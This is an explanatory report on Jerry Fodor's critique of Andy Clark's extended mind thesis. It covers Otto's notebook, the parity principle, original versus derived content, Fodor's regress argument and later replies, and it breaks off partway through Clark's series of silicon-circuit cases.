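# Jerry Fodor's critique of embodied and extended cognition, and Andy Clark's reply

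## The extended mind thesis and Fodor's view of the mind

The extended mind thesis holds that things outside the body, such as a notebook or a phone, can be literal parts of a person's mind when that person uses them in the right way. Andy Clark, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, defended it in *Supersizing the Mind* (2008). Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind at Rutgers University, reviewed the book in the London Review of Books on 12 February 2009. He rejected the thesis, mainly because he held that only minds have content, or meaning, that does not derive from something else. Clark answered on 26 March in a letter headed *Where is my mind?*. Clark thought that whether a device is part of a mind depends on how it works together with a brain, not on where the device is.

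The thesis was by then more than a decade old. In March 1995 Clark gave David Chalmers, then his colleague at Washington University in St Louis, a short article called "Mind and World: Breaching the Plastic Frontier". The two expanded it and renamed it "The Extended Mind", and the journal *Analysis* published it in 1998. According to a footnote, the authors are listed "in order of degree of belief in the central thesis", with Clark first. *Supersizing the Mind* reprints the paper as an appendix and opens with a foreword by Chalmers. He reports there that his belief has since grown, and that the iPhone he bought a month earlier is already taking over some of his brain's work. Fodor advised readers to begin with these two short pieces, and he took his main examples from them.

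### Fodor: thinking as the processing of representations

Fodor (1935–2017) made his name in the 1960s as a critic of behaviourism, which sought to explain what people do by laws linking stimulus to response. He thought that people act because of what they believe and want. John, for example, goes to the shop because he wants milk and believes that the shop sells it. A belief of this kind is a mental representation, an inner state that stands for something and helps cause behaviour. John's belief is about the milk at the shop, so it can be true or false, and it helps cause him to go there.

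Physical causes operate without regard to meaning, yet a train of thought that starts from truths tends to arrive at more truths. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* explains that Fodor accounted for this using Alan Turing's work on computation. Turing showed that a machine can transform symbols by their form alone, but in ways that fit their meanings. For example, a machine might store the sentences "If John ran, then Mary swam" and "John ran", and follow the rule that whenever it finds a string of the form "if P, then Q" together with the string P, it writes down Q. It will write "Mary swam" without needing to understand running or swimming, and if the first two sentences are true, so is the third. Fodor proposed that thinking is this sort of process, carried out by the brain on its own symbols. He called this system of symbols the language of thought. It has a grammar,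 and the meaning of a complex symbol depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined.

Fodor had two further arguments that thought has a grammar. The first is that thought is productive. Someone who can think that the dog is on the deck can also think that the dog, which chased the squirrel, is on the deck, and can keep extending the thought until memory or patience runs out. The second is that thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that the book is to the left of the cup can also think that the cup is to the left of the book. A finite stock of symbols with rules for combining them would explain both facts, just as a vocabulary and a grammar explain why people don't have to learn English one sentence at a time.

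The content of a state or sign is what it is about. In his review, Fodor calls the property of having content "intensionality (with an 's')", where most philosophers write "intentionality". He reserves the spelling with a "t" for intentions in the everyday sense of purposes. Logicians use "intensional" differently, for sentences in which swapping two names for the same thing can turn a truth into a falsehood. In the exchange with Clark, the word means only that a thing has content.

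Fodor was also an early functionalist. He held that a mental state is defined by its causal role in a larger system, not by the material it is made of, so creatures with very different insides could share a belief. He disagrees with Clark about whether an iPhone can be part of the mind because he thinks the phone has no content of its own. As a functionalist, he does not object that it is made of silicon rather than neurons, and although he says he takes mental events to be internal, he does not rest his case on the phone's location alone.

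### Clark: the body in thought, and the world in the mind

Clark begins his book with a conversation between the physicist Richard Feynman and the historian Charles Weiner. Weiner called Feynman's old notes and sketches a record of his day-to-day work. Feynman objected that he had done the work on the paper, and that the paper was not a record of something that had gone on in his head. Clark goes further and claims that Feynman was thinking on the paper.

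Clark contrasts two models of the mind. According to BRAINBOUND, all human thinking depends directly on the activity of the nervous system alone. The rest of the body is the brain's equipment for sensing and acting, and the world is where problems arise. On this view, a person who turns her head to see what is behind her is only supplying her brain with new input. According to EXTENDED, some of the operations that make up thinking are loops that run from the brain out through the body and surroundings and back.

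The book contains two claims that are easily confused. The milder one is embodied cognition, a family of views on which thinking depends on, or partly consists in, the workings of the body and its interactions with the world. Clark first illustrates this with walking. Honda's humanoid robot Asimo walks by precisely controlling the angle of every joint with motors, and it needs about sixteen times as much energy as a human to carry the same weight the same distance. Humans save effort by using the natural swing of their limbs and the springiness of muscle and tendon. Some toys, including ones from the nineteenth century, can walk down a ramp with no control system. The shape of the body does work that a controller would otherwise have to do, and Clark finds the same saving of effort in the way people move their eyes, gesture and scribble while they solve a problem.

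Hardly anyone disputes the weak form of this claim. Clark quotes the psychologist Esther Thelen's remark that cognition "arises from bodily interactions with the world", and comments that no sensible person is likely to disagree. The stronger form, on which a gesture may itself be a piece of thinking, is more contentious. But even that is not the extended mind thesis, since one could hold that people think with their hands as well as their brains and still regard the pencil in the hand as a tool. The extended mind thesis adds that the pencil and paper can be parts of the mind too. Fodor takes this second claim to be the subject of the book and the rest to be elaboration.

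Clark and Chalmers apply the extended mind thesis to processes such as working out whether a shape fits a gap, and to the many beliefs a person holds without currently thinking about them. They do not argue that consciousness extends into notebooks, and Chalmers writes in the foreword that the conscious core of the mind may well stay inside the head.

### The Tetris player

In the computer game Tetris, the player turns and steers falling shapes so that they fit together in rows at the bottom of the screen. Clark and Chalmers describe three people who have to judge whether such a shape will fit. The first rotates the shape in her imagination. The second can either do the same or press a button that rotates the image on the screen. The third lives in a science-fiction future and has a neural implant that performs the rotation as fast as the computer does.

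Clark and Chalmers argue that the three cases are alike in how much thinking they involve. The rotation in the implant seems clearly on a par with the rotation in imagination. The button and screen perform the same sort of computation as the implant, except that the work is spread across a person and a machine. Anyone who counts the implant's rotation as thinking but not the button's must therefore point to a difference other than being inside the skull, because whether the skull marks the boundary of thinking is the question at issue. Clark's *Memento's Revenge*, a later defence of the paper, adds a fourth player, a Martian born with the same machinery as the implant. He thinks nobody would hesitate to call what the Martian does mental rotation.

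People really do play in the first two ways. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated in 1994 that a player takes about 1,000 milliseconds to imagine a quarter-turn. Making the turn with the button takes about 100, plus about 200 to select the button. They also found that players often rotate a shape to find out whether it fits before deciding where to put it. Some push a shape to the side wall and back to be sure of the right column, although this at first takes it further from its destination. Kirsh and Maglio called such moves epistemic actions, meaning actions taken to get information or make a mental task easier. Maglio and two colleagues later found that the benefit of the extra rotations substantially outweighed the time they took.

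From these cases Clark and Chalmers draw a general rule. Suppose a part of the world functions as a process while someone works on a task. If "we would have no hesitation in recognizing" that process as part of the person's cognitive process were it "done in the head", then that part of the world "is (so we claim) part of the cognitive ...". The rule had no name in 1998. Clark later called it the parity principle and changed "recognizing" to "accepting" and "(so we claim)" to "(for that time)". The second change makes it explicit that a screen or a sheet of paper can be part of someone's thinking for the length of a task and no longer. Fodor quotes the later version and disputes whether anyone can apply it without first taking a side.

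Clark offers the principle as a rule of thumb for judging a process by what it does before asking where it happens. Chalmers, in his foreword, reads it as a presumption that a state is mental if it plays the same causal role as a mental state, unless someone can point to a relevant difference. On his reading, being outside the head is not by itself a relevant difference.

### Otto and Inga

Clark and Chalmers's second example addresses readers who might accept their whole argument about Tetris but still hold that beliefs, unlike some processing, are all in the head.

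Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. She thinks for a moment, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere. He writes down what he learns and looks it up when he needs it. He too hears about the exhibition, finds in the notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there.

Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Most beliefs are stored in memory like this, and a person has them even while asleep. Clark and Chalmers claim that Otto likewise had his belief before he opened the notebook, since the entry, like Inga's memory, is available when needed and guides what he does. We explain Inga's walk by her wish to see the exhibition and her belief about the address, and they see no reason to explain Otto's differently. They reject the alternative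 that Otto believed beforehand only that the address was in the notebook. He uses the notebook constantly, so every explanation of his behaviour would then need an extra term about it, which they call "one step too many".

Clark and Chalmers complete the argument by imagining Twin Otto, a physical duplicate of Otto from the skin inwards. Some time ago Twin Otto wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake, so he walks to 51st Street. If the notebook entries are beliefs, the two men differ in what they believe although nothing inside them differs.

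Plainly not every source of information can count, or anyone with a library card would believe the whole library. In *Memento's Revenge* Clark gives three conditions for an outside resource:

1. It is reliably available and the person typically uses it. Otto always has the notebook with him, and will not say that he "doesn't know" something until he has looked.
2. The person accepts what it supplies more or less automatically, with about the trust that he would give to a clear memory.
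3. The information in it is easy to get at when he needs it.

"The Extended Mind" mentions a fourth feature, that Otto consciously endorsed each entry in the past and wrote it down for that reason. Clark and Chalmers call the status of this feature "arguable", because people may acquire beliefs through subliminal perception without ever endorsing them. Clark's later list leaves it out.

Otto's notebook and the futuristic implant meet these standards, but a book on a shelf at home does not. Clark also rules out Google on a mobile phone, because people do not automatically trust what they find there. Other people usually fail to meet the standards, but there are exceptions. Clark and Chalmers cite a newspaper report about the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered names. His wife, who rarely forgot one, recognised people for him at crowded tournaments.

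### Two kinds of externalism

When Clark and Chalmers wrote, philosophers already used the name "externalism" for a different doctrine, one about the content of thoughts. In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a compound called XYZ instead of H2O. Oscar, on Earth, and his duplicate, on Twin Earth, each look at a glass and think "there's water in the glass". Oscar's thought is true only if the glass holds H2O, and his twin's is true only if it holds XYZ. So they think different things, although they are alike on the inside. Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that the social world also helps to determine what people's thoughts are about.

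Putnam and Burge made a claim about the contents of thoughts, which does not imply that any thinking happens outside the head. Similarly, what a photograph shows may depend on a bridge in Prague while the photograph itself lies in a drawer in Leeds. Clark distinguishes contents from vehicles, the physical items or processes that carry them. According to the extended mind thesis, some vehicles are outside the body. Dunja Jutronić (2024), in *How is Content Externalism Characterized by Vehicle Externalists*, calls the view about contents "what-externalism" and the view about vehicles "how-externalism".

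Clark and Chalmers call the older view passive and their own active. Oscar and his twin reach for the glass with identical movements, because the difference between H2O and XYZ affects their thoughts only through each man's history, not through anything happening at the time. If someone moved Oscar to Twin Earth overnight, he would still be thinking about H2O. Otto's notebook, by contrast, affects what he does now, since he would walk to a different street if the entry were changed.

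A philosopher can hold either view without the other. Chalmers says in the foreword that the extended mind thesis is compatible with both sides of the older debate. Fodor eventually sided with Putnam on content. In 1987 he still defended "narrow" content, a kind that Oscar and his twin would share, but he gave it up in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994). On his mature theory, the mental symbol for dogs is in the brain, but it means *dog* because of its causal connection with dogs in the world. He could therefore accept that what a thought is about depends on the thinker's surroundings, while denying that any part of the thought is outside the brain. His review obscures this because the "externalists" he attacks in it are those who accept the extended mind thesis, whereas he was himself an externalist in the older sense.

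## Original and derived content

The word "Paris" on a page is about a city only because people use it to talk about that city. Its content is derived, meaning that it depends on someone thinking about the word or using it in a certain way. A thought about Paris seems different, because nobody had to agree that it would be about Paris. Fodor calls the content of thoughts "underived", a term he borrows from the philosopher John Searle, and others call it "intrinsic" or "non-derived". This report uses the term "original content" for content that a thing has without getting it from anyone's thoughts.

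### Fodor's argument

In the London Review of Books Fodor first claims that only what is mental has content, so that an iPhone cannot be part of a mind. He then raises the obvious objection himself. A ringing phone means that someone is calling, and Otto's notebook is full of his friends' phone numbers. He revises the claim, and the argument becomes:

1. If something has content, then either it is part of a mind or its content derives from something that is.
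2. The content of Otto's notebook derives from Otto's thoughts and intentions. The entries mean something because he meant to record something when he wrote them.
3. So the fact that the notebook has content is no reason to count it as part of his mind.

Clark can accept all of this. He and Chalmers never argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because there is writing in it, which is true of any library book. They argued from what the entry does for Otto. Fodor's own wording is cautious too: the content of the entries "does not argue for its being part of Otto's mind". To show that the notebook is *not* part of Otto's mind, he needs a further premise:

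4. Every part of a mind has original content.

Fodor comes close to saying that a thing with derived content could never be part of a mind when he writes that "underived content is what minds and only minds have". But that could be true of whole minds without being true of each part, just as a sentence can be true or false although the word "of" cannot. He argues that Inga's memories have original content because she needn't think about them for them to have it. She just has them and acts on them. This gives no reason to believe the premise about parts of minds. His only defence of that premise is a separate argument that a regress would follow if remembering were like looking something up.

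Fodor also says that the general point has been in the literature for centuries and that he can't imagine why Clark doesn't mention it. Clark had discussed it at least three times. He published a critique of the idea of original content in 2005. A draft of "Memento's Revenge", with a section headed "Intrinsic Content", was online by February 2007, and Clark returned to the subject on pages 106 to 109 of *Supersizing the Mind*, the book Fodor was reviewing. In the draft and the book, Clark was answering the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, who had used a version of the argument against him in 2001.

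### Adams and Aizawa's criterion

Adams and Aizawa are in some ways closer to Clark than Fodor is. In *The bounds of cognition* (2001), they accept the parity principle and agree that the skull has no theoretical importance. Some spiders digest their prey outside their own bodies by injecting it with enzymes, and thinking might likewise have turned out to extend outside the skull. They propose to find out whether it does by looking for the "mark of the cognitive" and seeing which processes have it. They give two necessary conditions: cognitive states must involve original content, and cognitive processes must be of certain causal kinds, which cognitive science still largely has to discover.

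They say that Inga's memory meets the first condition and Otto's notebook does not. The shapes on a Tetris screen fail it differently, because they do not represent anything. They are the blocks the player has to fit together, whereas the shapes she rotates in imagination represent those blocks.

Adams and Aizawa base their case for the condition partly on how people understand sentences. Someone who hears "The horse raced past the barn fell" usually takes the sentence to be complete at "barn", and has to start again when "fell" arrives. Apparently the listener had already formed a hypothesis about the sentence's structure, and a hypothesis has content. This supports the claim that there is original content somewhere in thinking, but it does not show that everything involved in thinking has it. They admit that it is "unclear to what extent" each cognitive state must. The language of thought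 may include items like brackets and punctuation marks, which stand for nothing themselves but help to organise the symbols that stand for something.

In "Memento's Revenge" Clark quoted this admission and concluded that he had no objection left to answer. Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, protested that he had misread them. They meant that a process without any original content is not cognitive. The correction is fair, but the condition is now too weak to exclude the notebook. A mental bracket counts as part of thinking because it belongs to a process that also contains symbols with original content. Otto's looking up an address also involves such symbols, since some of the process happens in his brain. The notebook fails the condition only if we consider it on its own, and the dispute is about whether we should. Adams and Aizawa can answer that being connected to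 a thinking process does not make something part of it, just as the neuron that makes a muscle contract is not part of the muscle. That is true, but it does not depend on whether notebooks have original content.

In his book, Clark attributes to his opponents the dogma that some kinds of encoding could never be part of a cognitive process, whatever they were connected to. He concedes that no thinking system could consist entirely of notebooks and the like, so the brain's contribution is more basic. He compares this with planning and reasoning in language, which people probably could not do without older pattern-recognition skills they share with many other animals, but which still count as thinking. Fodor writes that "Externalism needs internalism; but not vice versa". Clark could agree that notebooks depend on brains in this way and still hold that a notebook can be part of a mind.

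### Imagined diagrams and Martian memories

Clark's main reply is that some things inside the head have derived content and still take part in thinking. He doubts that brain states have a special kind of content, but grants it for the sake of argument. Suppose someone solves a puzzle about sets by imagining a Venn diagram, with one circle for cats and another for black things. By convention, the overlap stands for whatever belongs to both sets, in this case black cats. Yet the imagined diagram is clearly part of her thinking. Clark used the example again in his letter to the London Review of Books, along with one about a person who imagines doing long division on paper and reads off the answer.

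Adams and Aizawa reply that a drawn circle and an imagined circle may get their meanings in different ways. Nobody would imagine Venn diagrams if nobody had invented them, but the same is true of cars, and it does not follow that a mental image of a car has its content by convention. They add that people have no way to make conventions about brain states. A community can agree that a yellow flag, rather than a white one, will mean surrender, but it cannot agree on what the firing of certain neurons will mean, because nobody can yet tell which neurons carry which thought.

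The argument about neurons seems too quick. The person with the puzzle can't identify her neurons, but she can pick out the left-hand circle in her image and decide that it will stand for cats. In the next puzzle she can let it stand for dogs. What the circle stands for depends on how she thinks of it, which is how Fodor describes derived content. But her image is also an image of circles, and she did not have to decide that. The example therefore shows that part of someone's thinking can have derived content as well as original content. The ink in Otto's notebook, by contrast, has only derived content.

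Clark considers a further objection. Reading the notebook may well produce states with original content in Otto's brain, but this doesn't show that the entry has original content before he reads it, as Inga's belief presumably does while it is stored. Clark calls this a harder question and answers with another thought experiment, in which Martians have brains that store pictures of printed words. When a Martian needs the information, his brain sends the picture to his visual system and he reads it. Clark thinks we would not hesitate to count this store as part of the Martian's cognitive equipment. He points out that some human memory experts recall a passage by picturing the page and inspecting it.

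The Martian is a closer match for Otto than the person with the Venn diagram, because the Martian stores pictures of ordinary writing. But someone could agree that these pictures are part of his memory and still deny that he believes what is written in them before he reads it. Someone who knows no Finnish could memorise the look of a Finnish page without believing anything written on it. The Martian can read, but until he does, he arguably remembers only what the page looked like. Clark and Chalmers need more than this for Otto, because they claim that he believes the museum is on 53rd Street before he opens the notebook.

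### Do memories have original content?

So far both sides have allowed that Inga's ordinary memories have original content. The philosopher Justin Fisher questioned even that, suggesting that long-term memories derive their content from the perceptions that produced them. Aizawa (2010), in *The Boundaries Still Stand*, answered that "derived" in this debate means "conventional". Suppose people agree that a row of strokes will stand for the number of strokes in it, and then build a machine that adds one stroke to any row. When the machine turns four strokes into five, it has in a sense derived a representation of the number five, but the row means five because of the people's agreement, not the machine's calculation. Similarly, a perception can produce a memory without one part of the brain setting a convention for another. Aizawa conceded that more work is needed on another of Fisher's examples,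 the representation of one thing's being *on* another, which may depend for its content on representations of the two things.

On this reading, Inga's memory has original content, while the English sentences in Otto's notebook have only derived content. Menary (2010), in *The holy grail of cognitivism*, notes that Adams and Aizawa concede that original and derived representations differ only in how they get their content, not in the content itself. He concludes that the distinction is not important for cognition. Inga's memory and Otto's entry both give the museum's address as 53rd Street, and both people use that information to get there. Fodor does not explain why the memory's history would make it the only one of the two that could belong to a mind, as anyone who holds that view needs to do.

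In *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, Chalmers challenges the premise itself in one line, replying that the content of items in biological memory is also derived, "from relations to conscious states". He doesn't elaborate, but presumably he means that a trace in Inga's brain is about 53rd Street because it can give rise to a conscious thought about 53rd Street. In that case, a memory can be part of a mind without having original content, and premise 4 is false. However, the reply depends on a view of content that Fodor doesn't share, since his theory explains the content of a mental symbol without mentioning consciousness. Aizawa could add that a relation between a memory and a conscious thought is not a convention.

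Daniel Dennett goes further and denies that anything has original content. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, describe a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. When a quarter goes in, the machine enters a state, Q, which we might say means "a quarter has arrived". If a metal slug puts it into state Q, the machine has made a mistake. Suppose someone then ships the machine to Panama, where it works just as well with the quarter-balboa, a coin struck in American mints from the same stock as the quarter. If the local drinks company chose the machine to accept quarter-balboas, state Q now means that a quarter-balboa has arrived, and an American quarter counts as a slug, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

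Fodor could accept this, because he thinks that a vending machine has only derived content. Dennett claims that people, though more sophisticated, also have only derived content. He says that if someone remembers a shopping list instead of writing it down, whatever stores it in the brain has "exactly the same status as the trails of ink on the paper".

Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, argues that people's thoughts have derived content too, because people are themselves artifacts, which natural selection designed to carry their genes into the future. He also doubts that we could settle what a person means by finding sentences in his brain. Dennett once stood in as a baseball umpire and jerked his thumb up, the signal for "out", while shouting "safe". He could not say which he had meant. A brain scan might have found both verdicts in the language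 of thought, but those sentences would have needed interpretation too.

If Dennett is right, Fodor can't use content to separate Inga's memory from Otto's entry. Adams and Aizawa object that derivation has to stop somewhere. If Mike's belief is about something only because Ike interprets him that way, then Ike's interpretation must have content too, and that content cannot always come from another interpreter. Natural selection would end the regress, and because it has no thoughts, the content that comes from it is original by Fodor's definition. Adams and Aizawa list the philosopher Ruth Millikan, whose account of the vending machine Dennett endorses, among those who have offered theories of original content. The real disagreement between Dennett and Fodor is about whether there is always a fact about what a mental state means. Fodor thinks there is, while Dennett thinks that once we have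 found the most sensible interpretation, there may be nothing further to discover.

### How a symbol comes to mean *dog*

Fodor therefore has to explain how a physical symbol in the brain could have content without deriving it from something else that has content. He can't use words like "means" or "is about", or he would be assuming what he wants to explain. He begins with what causes the symbol to occur. If DOG is a symbol in someone's language of thought, the simplest theory is that it means *dog* because dogs cause it to occur in her mind.

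The trouble is that other things cause it too. A fox in the distance on a dark night may make her think that she sees a dog. If a symbol meant whatever caused it, DOG would mean *dog or fox*, and her thought would be true. Nobody could ever mistake one thing for another. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and Fodor's solution is asymmetric dependence. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, a symbol means X if:

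1. It is a law that Xs cause the symbol.
2. If anything other than an X also causes the symbol, it does so only because Xs do, and Xs do not cause the symbol only because that other thing does.
3. This dependence holds at a single time. If Xs stopped causing the symbol, the other things would stop causing it at that same moment.

Foxes cause the symbol DOG only because dogs cause it and people mistake foxes for dogs. If dogs stopped causing DOG, foxes would too. But if someone learned to recognise foxes in the dark, foxes would no longer cause DOG in that person, while dogs still would. The link between foxes and DOG therefore depends on the link between dogs and DOG, but not the reverse. So DOG means *dog*, and a person who applies it to a fox is wrong.

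The third clause rules out cases in which one cause merely came first. Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a bell because they already salivated at food, but salivation does not mean *food*. Their response to the bell need not stop as soon as food no longer makes them salivate.

Adams and Aizawa, though they believe in original content, raised a serious difficulty for this account in 1994. A well-placed microelectrode could make the neurons for DOG fire whether or not dogs could. The electrode's effect does not depend on dogs' ability to make those neurons fire, so the second clause fails. Since a scientist could presumably do the same to almost any symbol in the brain, hardly any mental symbol would satisfy the theory. A drug might cause the same problem.

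Another objection is that a dog causes the symbol DOG through patterns of light on the retina, and it is hard to explain why the symbol means *dog* and not one of those patterns. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, no theory of this kind has won general agreement. The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* reports that three philosophers linked to Rutgers, Fodor's university, said people there accepted that the whole project had failed. The blogger thought it had made important progress.

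Nothing in the three clauses is about neurons or skulls, so an entry in Otto's notebook might satisfy them. A sentence's meaning depends on its words, so the word "museum" can serve as a test. Museums cause Otto to write "museum". So does an occasional art dealer's shop that he mistakes for a museum, but only because museums do. If museums stopped prompting him to write the word, the shops would too, whereas he could learn to recognise the shops and still write "museum" for museums. On the face of it, the written word meets the clauses as well as DOG does. A prankster could write "museum" in the notebook with no museum nearby, but that is no more of a problem for the notebook than the microelectrode is for the brain.

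Hardly anyone would accept that Otto's notebook has original content. Aizawa allows that a notebook could have it in principle, but says that a theory that attributed it to ordinary notebooks would be "very close to a reductio" of itself. The obvious remedy is to require that the causal links not depend on what the symbol means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a requirement on any theory of this kind, because the links are supposed to explain the meaning. This requirement excludes the notebook, since Otto writes "museum" when he sees one because he knows what the word means.

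Critics apply the same requirement to the brain. They ask why foxes should cause DOG only because dogs do. The natural answer is that DOG means *dog* and the person has mistaken a fox for a dog, but this again explains the links by the meaning. If Fodor has no better answer, his theory does not give original content to Inga's memories either. If he has one, the theory would apply equally to anything outside the head with the right links to the world. The notebook is a poor candidate because the words get into it only through Otto's thoughts, but a device that detected museums for itself would be a better one.

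## Remembering and looking something up

Fodor's second argument against counting the notebook as part of Otto's mind concerns the difference between remembering an address and looking it up. Before making it, he raises three objections to how Clark and Chalmers set up their case.

### Parts, parity and slippery slopes

Fodor asks in the London Review of Books whether minds literally have parts. Suppose Inga asks Otto where the museum is, and Otto looks in his notebook and tells her. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind because he consults it, then Otto's mind should be part of Inga's, because she consults him. A part of a part is also part of the whole, as a fingernail is part of the hand because it is part of a finger. The notebook would then be part of Inga's mind too, and she would lose part of her mind if Otto lost it. Fodor doubts that this could be literally true.

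Clark and Chalmers can deny that asking Otto makes him part of Inga's mind, because asking for directions once does not meet their conditions on trust and reliance. They allow that in "an unusually interdependent couple" one partner might hold beliefs for the other. If Inga relied on Otto for every address, and he relied on his notebook, Clark and Chalmers would probably have to accept Fodor's conclusion. That conclusion would be less strange, though, because losing the notebook would leave Inga unable to find her way around. As for whether minds have parts at all, Fodor himself says later in the review that Inga's memories may be "part of her mind".

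Fodor next considers the parity principle, which tests whether an outside process is cognitive by asking whether we would call it cognitive if it went on in the head. He owns a robot vacuum cleaner that turns through a random angle whenever it bumps into the couch, and he asks whether this would count as making a decision if it happened in the head. Fodor says the question is beside the point for anyone who thinks, as he guesses he does, that mental events are internal by definition. Such a person will deny that anything outside is a decision, whatever they would say about the same process inside. Clark would object that this begs the question against him. Fodor agrees, but says the parity principle also begs the question against the opposing view, so the result is at best a stand-off.

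Fodor is right that the parity principle will not convert someone who thinks that location matters in itself. Clark and Chalmers challenge such a person to say why it matters. They argue that if being in the head affects whether something is a belief, some more basic difference must explain why. Fodor in effect accepts this challenge, since the rest of his review tries to identify such a difference.

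Fodor's last preliminary objection is that Clark relies on a slippery slope. Small steps lead from being poor to being rich, but it doesn't follow that the poor are rich, or that only prejudice makes us distinguish them. Likewise, a gradual series of cases between Inga's memory and Otto's notebook would not show that both are parts of minds.

Wadham's *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind* describes Clark's somewhat different argument. Clark challenges his opponents to name a feature that Inga's memory has, that Otto's notebook lacks, and that every belief must have. For each suggestion, he invents a character who lacks the feature but still seems to have beliefs. For example, people who hear a list tend to remember the last items best, and Otto's notebook shows no such effect. Clark imagines a Martian whose memory doesn't show it either, and thinks we would still say that the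 Martian remembers things.

Wadham objects that the argument depends on an undefended assumption about what mental kinds are like. In Fodor's example, taking a single pound from a rich man never makes him poor, but taking all his pounds does. Similarly, a belief might be able to lack any one of its usual features but not most of them at once. The Martian lacks one feature, whereas Otto's notebook lacks several. Fodor lets the point go "out of sheer goodness of heart", but he could have pressed it further.

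### The regress argument

Clark and Chalmers had said that explaining Otto's walk by a belief about his notebook is needlessly complicated, just as it would be to explain Inga's walk by a belief about her memory. Fodor answers that simplicity only helps us choose between theories that explain equally well. In his view, treating the two cases alike makes it impossible to explain how Inga remembers anything. His argument in the London Review of Books can be set out as follows:

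1. Otto gets to the museum by consulting his notebook. To do this he must already have memories in his head, such as the memory that he keeps addresses in the notebook.
2. Suppose Inga's remembering worked in the same way. Before she could consult her memory of the address, she would have to consult another memory, which told her that she remembered the address.
3. But to consult that memory she would need a further one, and so on without end. She would never leave the house.
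4. So Inga must have some memories that she can use without consulting others first.
5. Otto therefore goes through a step that Inga does not, and outside records depend on inside memories in a way that inside memories do not depend on outside records.

Steps 2 to 4 are sound, but Clark and Chalmers never said that Inga consults a memory about her memory. They gave this as an example of an explanation nobody should want, and claimed that Otto doesn't need the extra belief either. Perhaps he reaches for the notebook when he needs an address much as a typist reaches for a key, without first thinking about where it is. His habit depends on his brain, but having a habit is different from consulting a record. If so, Otto's case involves no more of a regress than Inga's.

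It is harder to deny that Otto does something extra. In his foreword to Clark's book, Chalmers asks why Otto reached for his notebook. The natural answer is that he wanted to get to the museum, did not know where it was, and believed he could look it up in the notebook. This answer implies that he lacked the belief Clark and Chalmers attribute to him. But if we ask why Otto then walked north, it seems natural to say he believed the museum was in that direction. Chalmers concludes that whether we credit Otto with the belief can depend on what we are trying to explain. He compares Otto to a person who hesitates before saying that 7 times 8 is 56. We might explain her hesitation by saying she didn't know the answer and had to work it out, but explain her perfect score on a test by saying she knew her tables.

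Even if Fodor is right that Otto must first remember something about his notebook, that would not show that the notebook is no part of his mind, because people often reach one memory through another. Farkas, in *Two versions of the extended mind thesis* (2012), gives the example of someone who has to recite the first four lines of a poem to recall the fifth, but still knows the fifth line. Farkas also describes working out the date of her first visit to the museum from her memories of various trips to New York. The regress argument proves only that a person must be able to use some memories directly, so the entries in Otto's notebook could still be among the memories he reaches through others.

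Clark also argues that something a person consults can still be part of the mind, since people consult their own mental images, such as the imagined Venn diagram. That seems right too. The regress argument does establish that nobody's memory could consist entirely of notebooks, but Clark had already conceded this.

### Keeping beliefs up to date

Daniel Weiskopf (2008), in *Patrolling the mind's boundaries*, describes a difference that has more to do with how people use what they remember. He accepts that a belief is whatever plays the role of a belief, and that something outside the head could in principle do so. But he thinks part of that role is to change when related beliefs change. If you believe Sam and Max are married, you will probably believe they live at the same address, and if you learn they have divorced, you will probably stop believing it. This usually happens quickly and without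 effort.

Weiskopf imagines Waldo, whose memory fails only from time to time. Waldo writes in his notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street. Later he hears that the city has demolished the museum to build a road, and he remembers this in the ordinary way. If he also remembers that the museum café makes a good latte, he will now give up that belief. But if he has written this in the notebook instead, the note will stay unchanged.

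Otto is worse off, because his notebook may give the museum's address on page 10 and record its demolition on page 20. If the entries are beliefs, Otto believes both that the museum is on 53rd Street and that it no longer exists, and it is hard to say what someone with those beliefs will do. A larger notebook would be more useful to him but would probably contain more such contradictions.

Weiskopf claims that new information typically alters a person's related beliefs, but changes a notebook only if its owner goes through the pages. Someone who did this conscientiously could meet his standard, but he doubts that many people do, if any. Ordinary people can also hold contradictory beliefs. Farkas gives the example of someone who believes that she has a dentist's appointment on Wednesday afternoon and also that she will attend a lecture then, without noticing the conflict. Weiskopf's standard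 allows for such lapses because it does not require perfect consistency.

Another possible remedy, which Farkas mentions, is to give Otto a smart organiser that updates its entries automatically. If Otto entered the news of the demolition, the organiser could correct the address and delete the café. It would help Waldo less, because he keeps the news in his head, where the organiser cannot access it. Weiskopf gives his own example of a better device, which is plugged directly into the brain of a woman called Wanda. It stores information in the same format as her biological memory and continuously exchanges information with it. He thinks the states of such a device would be far better candidates for beliefs than notebook entries are.

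Weiskopf's objection is stronger than Fodor's regress because it concerns how the entry functions after Otto has written it down. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto's entry explains his behaviour in the same way that Inga's memory explains hers. That is true on the day of the exhibition but may not be after the museum is demolished, when Otto could consult his notebook and set off for a building that Inga knows has gone. The objection doesn't refute the general thesis, since it applies to paper notebooks because of how they work rather than where they are.

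### From the lobster to the memory glasses

In his letter to the London Review of Books, Clark presents Fodor with a series of cases, each a little closer to the notebook than the last. In the first, according to Clark, researchers at the University of California's Institute for Nonlinear Science deliberately damaged a neuron in a California spiny lobster and replaced it with a silicon circuit, which restored the lobster's control of its rhythmic chewing. Fodor could easily accept this case, and Clark expects him to say that chewing is not mental enough to matter.

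Clark next imagines Diva, who suffers minor brain damage and can no longer do simple division using her brain alone. Doctors add a silicon circuit outside her brain, and she can divide just as before. Clark says that this case alone, if one accepts it, establishes the key principle of his book, which is that non-biological things can form parts of larger circuits that count as cognitive if they connect to the brain in the right way.

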